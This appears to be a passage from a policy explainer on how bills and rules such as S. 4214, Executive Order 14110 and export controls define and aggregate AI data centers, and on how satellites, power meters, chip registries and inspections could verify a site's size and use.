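The law would still have to specify which chips count. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 export rule covers only chips and servers in certain export categories, which leaves out most ordinary processors. A site law would need a similar list, and a rule for chips that are broken or still in their boxes.

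Power is easier to report, but "rated capacity" needs a definition too. Data centers often have spare transformers and generators so that a failure doesn't stop the computers. A site that can never use more than 20 MW might have 40 MW of electrical equipment. The rating should therefore be the most power that the computers, cooling and other equipment can draw at the same time.

Power drawn is a better guide to fuel use and emissions. A 20 MW site running at the usual 60 to 80 percent of capacity would average 12 to 16 MW. But a threshold based on one month's average could cover a site in a busy December and not in a quiet January. Capacity or the year's highest load would work better for a duty that should last all year.

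Rack density and liquid cooling indicate what kind of equipment a site has, not how much, so they are useful in a threshold only when combined with another measure, as in S. 4214. The bill's figure of 20 kilowatts per rack is low for AI hardware. Two servers with eight H100s each together need about 20 kilowatts, and a rack of 72 GB200s needs about 137 kilowatts.

Network speed has a similar weakness. Executive Order 14110 required links above 100 gigabits per second. AI servers often have 400 for each chip, but many ordinary cloud servers now have more than 100 in total. The requirement would exclude a collection of unconnected computers but do little to separate AI from other cloud computing.

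### "At scale" and "upgrading" in S. 4214

In the U.S. Senate text of S. 4214, an AI data center consists of all the buildings and stationary equipment that meet three conditions:

- They stand on a single site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites."
- The same company, or companies under common control, own or operate them, even if the site has many occupants.
- They develop or run AI models "at scale," or they exceed 20 MW and have either liquid cooling or the ability to deliver 20 kilowatts to a single rack.

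The bill never defines "at scale." The phrase could refer to the number of chips, the number of users or the size of the models. A startup might serve a million people from a 2 MW site, while a pharmaceutical company might use a 15 MW site for a few hundred scientists. Either site could be "at scale" on one reading and not on another. This part of the definition has no minimum size, so 20 MW isn't the bill's lower limit, even though it is the only megawatt figure in the bill.

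The 20 MW alternative doesn't mention AI, so officials can apply it from a site's design documents without knowing what the chips compute. But it would also cover a large liquid-cooled supercomputer used only for weather forecasting. And because the bill refers to "a single server rack," one dense rack could bring a 60 MW site full of ordinary servers under the freeze. Requiring a minimum share of dense racks would fix that.

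Another U.S. Senate (2026) bill, which Senator Mark Warner's office posted in July, uses a percentage instead of "at scale." At least 20 percent of the data center must be for developing or operating AI. This is clearer, but the definition doesn't say whether to measure floor space, electricity or servers. Suppose AI racks take up 5 percent of the floor and use ten times as much power per square foot as the other racks. Their share of the electricity is:

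(5 × 10) ÷ (5 × 10 + 95 × 1) ≈ 34 percent

The site would count as an AI data center if measured by electricity but not if measured by floor space. Warner's definition also requires at least one graphics processing unit (GPU). Amazon's Trainium2 chips aren't GPUs, so New Carlisle might not qualify unless Amazon had a GPU somewhere on the site.

S. 4214 is just as unclear about what counts as "upgrading," and not only for repairs that add computing power. Replacing New Carlisle's chips with more efficient ones would be an upgrade if officials measured TPP, but not if they measured megawatts. It is also unclear whether better cooling would count, since it adds no chips but makes room for more. If a 1,000 MW site reduced its power usage effectiveness from 1.4 to 1.2, the power available for computing would rise from 714 to 833 MW, enough to run 17 percent more chips.

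A third uncertainty is whether the freeze covers converting an ordinary site to AI use. It applies to the construction or upgrading of "new or existing artificial intelligence data centers," and a 60 MW cloud site without dense racks or liquid cooling becomes one only when its owner installs AI hardware. Officials could treat that work as construction of a new AI data center, and the sponsors would presumably agree, but the bill should make this explicit. It could define upgrading as any work that raises a site's aggregate TPP or rated power above its level on the day the law took effect. Officials would then need an inventory of each site's chips as of that day.

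Vague wording can also spread from one bill to another. An amendment submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives reuses the definition in S. 4214 for a different duty, which is to remove AI data centers or order the companies that lease the property to remove them. A company that misjudged "at scale" might have to stop building under the freeze, but under the amendment it could lose a site that was already running.

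### What counts as one site

Legislators use an aggregation rule to count several buildings as one site, so that a campus of ten 15 MW buildings isn't treated as ten small sites. The rule can depend on the distance between the buildings, their ownership, their electrical connections or the work they do together.

S. 4214 combines distance and ownership. "Contiguous" sites touch each other, and "adjacent" ones are at least close. "Otherwise connected" is harder to interpret. A power line connects Colossus 2 to its gas turbines in Mississippi. If a power line counts as a connection, the turbines are part of the AI data center, and adding another turbine might count as upgrading it. If an optical fiber counts, nearly all of a cloud company's sites could be one data center, because the company's network joins them.

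Air pollution law has had a similar dispute. Under federal permit rules, equipment on "contiguous or adjacent" properties under common control can count as one source of pollution. EPA treated a gas plant in Michigan and about 100 wells spread over 43 square miles as one source because they worked as one system. A federal appeals court rejected that reasoning in Summit Petroleum v. EPA in 2012, holding that "adjacent" meant physically close. EPA later set a quarter-mile distance in its rules for oil and gas.

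A court might read "otherwise connected" in S. 4214 narrowly too, since the words before it are about physical position. But the pollution rule lacked this phrase, and a court would try to give it some meaning. A fixed distance, like the 10 kilometers that Epoch AI usually uses, would settle the matter more cheaply than a lawsuit.

Broadband Breakfast described H.R. 9183, the environmental reporting bill, as applying to a facility or connected group above 50 MW. The Senate version, S. 4727, uses the same phrase as S. 4214 for connected sites but has no ownership test. If two competitors each ran a 30 MW AI building on neighboring lots, the buildings could count as one 60 MW data center under S. 4727, but they would be two 30 MW sites under S. 4214. Neighbors have a reason to care about the combined noise and water use, but S. 4727 doesn't specify which competitor would file the report or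 how either would get the other's figures.

S. 4727 covers infrastructure for "inference, training, pre-training, fine-tuning, or deployment at scale." The phrase "at scale" may apply to the whole list or only to deployment. If it applies only to deployment, a 55 MW data center with one small AI training project could have to report. A mistake here would mean some paperwork for the operator, while the same mistake under S. 4214 could stop construction.

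The U.S. House of Representatives' *No Harm Data Centers Act* (2026), H.R. 8033, uses the electrical connection instead. It groups facilities that share a single point of interconnection with the grid and covers them if their combined peak demand exceeds 50 MW. Most of the facilities must mainly contain computing equipment, but they need not run AI. This rule suits the bill's purpose, which is to make data centers pay for grid upgrades, and a utility can easily apply it. It suits AI oversight less well because a campus with two grid connections could count as two data centers even if all its chips worked on one model. Abilene, for example, has two substations.

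Executive Order 14110 counted together the machines in a single data center that were connected by fast links, directly or through other machines, but it didn't say whether a campus with eight buildings was one data center or eight. S. 5616 dropped "single" and required only that the machines be "physically co-located." Its definition included fast links but didn't require them, so machines with slower links in the same place could also count.

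The export rule relies least on physical boundaries. Its limit of 12,000,000 TPP for restricted customers applies to a single data center or across "linked data centers." Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole," with no limit on the distance between them. But this definition also fits an ordinary cloud service well, since cloud companies routinely move users between regions and keep copies of their data in several places.

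A law can avoid defining where a site ends by counting everything a company owns. The export regulations have also done this. A copy from August 2026 on CustomsMobile, a website with customs rules, includes a limit for certain approved data center companies, which could put no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside a group of listed countries. The total covered chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. Because a rule like this regulates whole companies, a town or a security inspector would learn little from it alone about the campus nearby.

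### Training across several campuses

Aggregation has become more important because one training run can use several campuses. Google wrote in its 2023 technical report that it had trained the largest Gemini model on chips in multiple data centers, and in 2025 it reported the same for Gemini 2.5. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that a dedicated network connected its new Fairwater site near Atlanta to the one in Wisconsin, about 700 miles away, so that the two sites could work together on training.

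Electricity is a large part of the reason, because a company that can't get 2 GW in one place may be able to get 1 GW in each of two. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*, reported that clusters with more than 100,000 AI chips were outgrowing single data centers, and that Google, Cisco and the chipmaker Marvell were working on "scale-across" networks between regions. Shilov (2026), in *Marvell details vision of optically-interconnected data centers spanning across thousands of kilometers*, reported that Marvell has plans for optical links between data centers that far apart.

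Google's 2023 report explains how the work can be divided. Groups of chips inside a data center split the model among themselves, which requires constant communication. Different data centers then work on different parts of the training data. A simple version with two campuses has four steps:

1. Each campus starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each processes its own batch of text and calculates how the model's weights should change.
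3. The campuses exchange these changes and average them.
4. Both apply the average, so their copies are identical again, and start on the next batch.

The campuses need to communicate only in the third step, but then have a lot to send. For a model with a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, the changes come to 16 trillion bits. One 100-gigabit link would take 160 seconds to carry them, and a thousand such links would take 0.16 seconds. Distance adds much less delay, because light crosses 700 miles of fiber in about 0.006 seconds. Two distant campuses can therefore work as one if the operator pays for enough fiber.

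In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers described DiLoCo, a training method that matched ordinary training in small experiments while sending 500 times less data. Those experiments were too small to show that frontier developers could do the same. If they can, a minimum network speed will become a worse test of whether sites are working together.

This makes a definition limited to one building, or even one campus, less useful. Suppose two campuses have 80,000 H100s each because neither local grid can support more. Each can do about 7.9 × 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, below the threshold in Executive Order 14110. Together they can do 1.6 × 10^20. A single campus with all 160,000 chips would have had to report, although it might train a model only slightly faster than the two working together.

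The opposite mistake is to add sites together because a network connects them. Almost every large cloud company would then have one enormous "site," and the threshold would no longer distinguish an AI campus from a small data center that stores photographs. Legislators could instead add sites together only if they had worked on the same training run during the past year. Owners and their customers know which sites have done so, but outsiders would find this harder to establish than a distance or an address. A new campus would also have no history to report.

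### One operator under four definitions

The differences are easier to see with an invented company that has four sites:

- a 15 MW AI hall that runs a chatbot on liquid-cooled GB200s
- a 60 MW ordinary cloud site with air cooling, no AI chips and racks of less than 20 kilowatts
- two 300 MW campuses, 500 miles apart, that use GB200s and train a model together

At 2.7 kilowatts and 2.5 H100-equivalents per GB200, the AI hall has about 14,000 H100-equivalents, or 222 million TPP. Each campus has about 281,000, or 4.4 billion TPP. The table applies each definition as if the law covered all four sites, and it assumes that a fiber link alone doesn't make sites "otherwise connected."

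| Site | S. 4214 | Executive Order 14110 | H.R. 9183 | November 2026 export rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 MW AI hall | Only if it runs AI "at scale" | No | No | If restricted customers use more than about 5 percent of it |
| 60 MW cloud site | No | No | No | No |
| Two 300 MW campuses | Yes, both | Yes, as two separate clusters | Yes, both | If restricted customers use more than about 0.13 percent of their combined capacity |

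All four definitions can cover the large campuses and leave out the ordinary cloud site, as most supporters of AI rules would want. They differ on the small hall. S. 4214 probably covers it, because running a chatbot with many users sounds like AI "at scale." The hall has far too few chips to fall under Executive Order 14110 and too little power to fall under H.R. 9183.

If fiber makes sites "otherwise connected," S. 4214 would treat all four sites as one AI data center of 675 MW, and the company couldn't expand the cloud site either. H.R. 9183 would also combine them. That could make its reports less useful, because people near one campus couldn't work out from a single water total how much of their own supply it was using. An environmental law should therefore keep distant sites separate even when they share a training run.

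Under Executive Order 14110, the two campuses count as separate however closely they work together. The order might not have covered them if each building counted as its own data center. With three equal buildings on each campus, a building would have about 93,600 H100-equivalents. Those could perform 9.3 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits, just below the threshold, or 1.9 × 10^20 at 8 bits, well above it. The order didn't specify the bit length or define "data center," and whether the government heard about 600 MW of AI computing would depend on both.

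The export rule depends on customers, so its results can change without any construction. Suppose the campuses are abroad and each provides 7 million TPP to the same Chinese company. Neither exceeds 12 million, but if they count as linked data centers, the total is 14 million and the license requirement applies. The cloud site has no covered chips, so it adds nothing even if linked to the others.

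Customers matter for a domestic registry too. The invented company owns all the sites it trains on, but Anthropic's large sites belong to other companies. A rule that aggregated sites by owner would split those sites among several companies, and Anthropic's total available capacity would not appear. To show who could carry out a very large training run, a registry would have to list each site's owner and largest customers, with the capacity available to each in TPP.

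## Whether outsiders can check the size and use of a site

A registry is only useful if somebody can check its entries. Officials, a rival government or members of the public may want to know whether a site exists, how much capacity it has, and what its chips are running. For a large campus, satellite images can usually confirm that the site exists and give a rough estimate of its capacity, but they show almost nothing about what the chips are computing.

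*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten verification methods by the cooperation they need. A country can use some of them alone, others require the country being checked to let inspectors in, and the rest depend on agreements about the hardware. A government can check its own companies more easily than it can check a rival, because it can demand the companies' documents and enter their buildings.

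### How researchers find a site

According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI finds most sites through news reports, company announcements, social media and other databases. For example, The New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi. Epoch AI's researchers read that some were in Madison County, searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana.

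A data center can look like a warehouse or a factory from above, so Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. It also warns that images alone may not be enough to find a site, because many data centers look so generic. In practice, analysts use a tip to narrow the search and then confirm the site with an image.

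On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its list of sites covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. The list leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and misses many below 100 MW.

The missing capacity isn't necessarily secret. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that Epoch AI's sales data link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a particular company. About 1.1 million of the others went to China, and 3.4 million went to smaller companies or unknown owners. A government that knows who bought a chip still doesn't know which building it is in, but it can ask the buyer.

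### From cooling fans to megawatts

After locating a site, Epoch AI estimates its capacity mainly from the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that the chips use turns into heat. The method has six steps:

1. Buy a satellite image in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less, identify the type of cooling equipment, and count the units and their fans.
2. Estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using a statistical model built from the specifications of hundreds of products.
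3. Multiply by the number of units, then divide by an overhead factor, because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lights. The result is the IT power.
4. Multiply the IT power by the site's peak power usage effectiveness to get its total power.
5. Compare the result with other evidence, such as substations, company statements and the air-quality permits that diesel generators need.
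6. Infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying about three months earlier, and divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry counts 3 gallons per minute as one "ton" of cooling, which for a cooling tower is 4,396 watts, so:

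144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent. In other cases, Epoch AI's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values. Epoch AI had adjusted the model using these cases, so the results are weaker evidence than a blind test would be. Product specifications suggest that the error could in principle reach a factor of two, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

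At Colossus 2, an estimate from satellite imagery came fairly close to the company's own figure. A September 2025 image showed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW, according to Epoch AI. SpaceX's filing for its initial public offering gave about 210 MW for the first group of chips. Epoch AI thinks this figure covers only the servers and that other IT equipment brings the total to 239 MW. The estimate from the chillers was therefore 5 percent below the filing's figure and 16 percent below Epoch AI's adjusted total.

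Estimates of a site's power are more reliable when they draw on several sources. Epoch AI had six sources for the power of each building at Abilene, with figures from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. With less evidence, a mistake about the equipment can ruin an estimate. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Estimating power from cooling equipment doesn't work at all for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

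Converting megawatts to chips adds more error, because images don't show which chips are inside. This is partly why the estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus had such a wide range.

Even rough estimates can expose false claims. Colossus 2 was claimed to have reached 1 GW, but satellite images in January 2026 showed only about 350 MW of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The Federation of American Scientists found a similar gap at a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from that month showed unfinished foundations. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures," but the steel frame was still incomplete in August.

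Outsiders have also caught a company exceeding its permits. At the older Colossus site in Memphis, xAI's permits covered 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an airplane in April 2025 showed 35. xAI began removing the extra turbines after residents complained. A recent high-resolution satellite image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars, which is a lot for a neighborhood group but very little for a government.

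### What an authority could add

A government can require operators to hand over documents and let inspectors in, so it doesn't have to count fans. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how ready they were in April 2026. "Near-term" means the mechanism still needs engineering work but no fundamental research, and "requires R&D" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype. The table lists the mechanisms that matter most for checking a site.

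| Mechanism | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Power metering | Roughly how much computing a site could be doing | Deployable now; near-term for telling AI from other work |
| Cloud providers' records | Which customers used how many chips, and for how long | Deployable now |
| Physical inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Deployable now |
| Customs and trade data | Where shipments of chips went | Deployable now |
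| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Near-term |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software; requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Metering built into chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Requires R&D |
| Attestation | Which program a chip ran, confirmed by the chip's own cryptographic signature | Requires R&D |

The ratings are one researcher's judgment of the published literature, not a survey of engineers. In these ratings, methods for checking how big a site is are much closer to ready than methods for checking what it does.

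Utility meters are the simplest addition to satellite imagery. They measure power far more accurately than satellites can, and utilities already have them at every large site on the grid. A campus with its own gas turbines would need a separate meter.

For computing capacity, officials would need to know the chips. Sellers could report serial numbers to a registry, and inspectors could compare it with what they find. They wouldn't have to look at every chip. Suppose an operator declares 100,000 chips but 1 percent of them are missing. If an inspector looks for 300 chosen at random, the chance of discovering that at least one is missing is:

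1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 percent

Inspections take a lot of work, though, and cover only the day of the visit. Cameras could help between visits. Inspectors could also visit during construction to check for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear facilities.

A chip can help prove its location. A server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. This could show that a chip has left the country, but it isn't precise enough to identify a building. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

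Chips that reliably report how much they have computed are much further off. An H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding bugs, not for preventing an owner from falsifying them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop a trustworthy version and another four years for enough chips to include it. A law that relied on this technology could not work fully until the early 2030s.

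### What the chips are doing

*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that training and inference need similar amounts of power. Training draws power more steadily than inference, but so does a long climate simulation. Cooling equipment is even less informative, because engineers choose it for the most heat a site might produce, whatever the source.

Thermal images can show whether a site is running, but not necessarily what it is used for. SatVu, a company with heat-sensing satellites, released an image of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, that shows heat from the cooling systems and substations. The site belongs to a bitcoin-mining company, and chips that mine bitcoin give off heat just as AI chips do.

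More frequent power readings can help show whether a site is training AI. In a typical training run, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause to exchange results, about once a second. Power use rises and falls with this rhythm, which hourly readings miss. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter for a whole facility could detect the rhythm by taking at least two readings a second. When the operator wasn't trying to hide anything, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

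A day has 288 five-minute periods, so at that rate a site with no training run would set off about three false alarms a day. Officials would have to look for a pattern over a longer time. An operator could also try to disguise a training run. Over a full day, the method still caught most disguised runs, and the most effective disguise made training much more expensive. The study's main weakness is that all its data came from a simulation. Kimpson and colleagues also note that other machines with a similar rhythm would trigger the alarm.

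Tests on real hardware have been much smaller in scale. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power of a single Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. Fitting a power probe to every chip at a large campus would be a huge job. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that chips already report, which would be much cheaper, but the authority would have to trust data from the operator's own machines.

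Even a perfect classifier would reveal only the type of work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a form of accounting in which the operator declares every large use of its chips, and inspectors check that the declarations are true and add up to the site's capacity.

Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves copies of the model's weights at regular intervals and records the data used in each interval. Inspectors choose a few intervals, rerun them on computers they trust, and see whether they get the same weights. If the developer divided the run into 1,000 equal parts, repeating ten would take 1 percent of the original computation. Ansari rates this method as requiring R&D, partly because nobody has shown that it is secure against a developer who prepares false records.

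Baker and colleagues also suggest devices that record the data moving between chips, whistleblower protections, and staff interviews. The last two need no new hardware. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 on Gemini, so a secret training run at that scale would have many potential witnesses. There may be fewer witnesses if AI takes over more of the research.

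It is unclear how soon this could work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify AI work in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would install special-purpose monitoring hardware and build a data center, checked by both sides, where they could analyze the results without exposing secrets. Baker and colleagues think determined governments could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them.

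### How small a site can be before outsiders miss it

A gigawatt campus is nearly impossible to hide. It needs rows of cooling equipment and large power lines, and Scher and colleagues say the power lines are easy to see even in public satellite images. At the other extreme, four servers with eight H100s each fit in an ordinary room. They need about 40 kilowatts, which many commercial buildings can supply, and someone outside would see nothing unusual.

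The smallest site that satellites can identify is somewhere between about 10 and 100 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the method might fail below about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. The Federation of American Scientists limited its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may be in existing buildings without distinctive equipment. The 10 MW figure is probably too optimistic for an analyst who doesn't already know where to look. 10,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about ten months, so a developer could train a model covered by California's law at a site that might be barely detectable by satellite.

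Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as thresholds fall, searching for hidden sites will stop working before other forms of enforcement do. Tracking new chips from the factory stays effective longer because only a few companies can make them, but it can't account for chips sold before the tracking began. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) accept that small amounts of unregistered computing power would probably remain even with an international registry, but they think the system could still govern the most powerful models.

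This is what the limits of detection mean for the main thresholds:

| Threshold | Approximate power | What outsiders can see | What an authority would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents (MIRI's draft agreement) | 18 kW | Nothing distinctive | Chip registry, sales records, informants |
| 500 kW of IT power (EU reporting) | 0.5 MW or a little more | Usually nothing distinctive | Operators' reports, utility meters |
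| 12,000,000 TPP for restricted customers (export rule) | About 1 MW | Perhaps the site, but not its customers | Provider and ownership records |
| 20 MW with dense racks or liquid cooling (S. 4214) | 20 MW | Often the site, but not its racks | Meter, design documents, a visit |
| 50 to 100 MW (H.R. 9183, FERC, Texas, H.R. 9340) | 50 to 100 MW | Usually the site and its rough power | Meter or connection records |
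| 10^20 operations per second (Executive Order 14110, S. 5616) | About 40 to 140 MW, depending on the chips and bit length | Usually the site and its rough power | Chip inventory |
| 10^25 or 10^26 training operations (EU, California) | None fixed | Not the training run | Records of each run |

Outside estimates are least useful for sites close to the threshold. If an estimate may be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, a site that appears to have 20 MW could have anywhere from 14 to 28 MW. An estimate that uncertain is enough to justify an inspection but is weak grounds for a fine. A gigawatt campus would be far above every threshold in the table even if the estimate were off by a factor of two.

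The ban on upgrades in S. 4214 would be harder to enforce than its ban on construction, because outsiders may see no change when an old building gets new chips. Reporting under the EU's 500 kW threshold can work mostly without outside detection of sites, because an operator that fails to report its energy figures does little harm. A breach of MIRI's limit would be just as hard to see from outside, but a single hidden cluster could defeat the limit's purpose.

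### Secrecy, security and cost

Operators and governments can object that checks would expose what they most want to protect. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* calls this a "transparency-security tradeoff," in which even a site's location or capacity could reveal other strategic information. Spies could also use monitoring equipment to gain access.

One reply is to collect only what the rule needs. A sealed power meter that detects tampering can report energy use without access to a company's models or data. To check the models themselves, the board suggests confidential computing, in which a developer and an evaluator run a program that both have reviewed and learn only the result. The board concedes that this method probably wouldn't withstand every attack by a government. Countries could do the most sensitive checks in a neutral data center they build and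 guard together.

Another objection is that the power to monitor chips could become a power to control them. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist any system that lets the United States switch them off remotely. Baker and colleagues would limit checks to operations with thousands of chips, which would exclude universities and small companies. They would also require several parties to approve any enforcement through the hardware. A domestic reporting law avoids most of this problem because metering and inspections don't require the ability to switch chips off.

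Expert estimates of what it would take to build verification into hardware range from tens of millions of dollars and two years to "total impossibility," according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Those estimates are for a system that rival governments could trust. Reading meters and visiting a few dozen very large sites would cost very little compared with building the sites, but the cost would rise quickly if a low threshold covered thousands of small ones.

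Ansari recommends that governments fund research on the unfinished mechanisms but not pass laws that depend on them already existing. A law passed now would have to rely on declarations, meters, purchase records and inspections.
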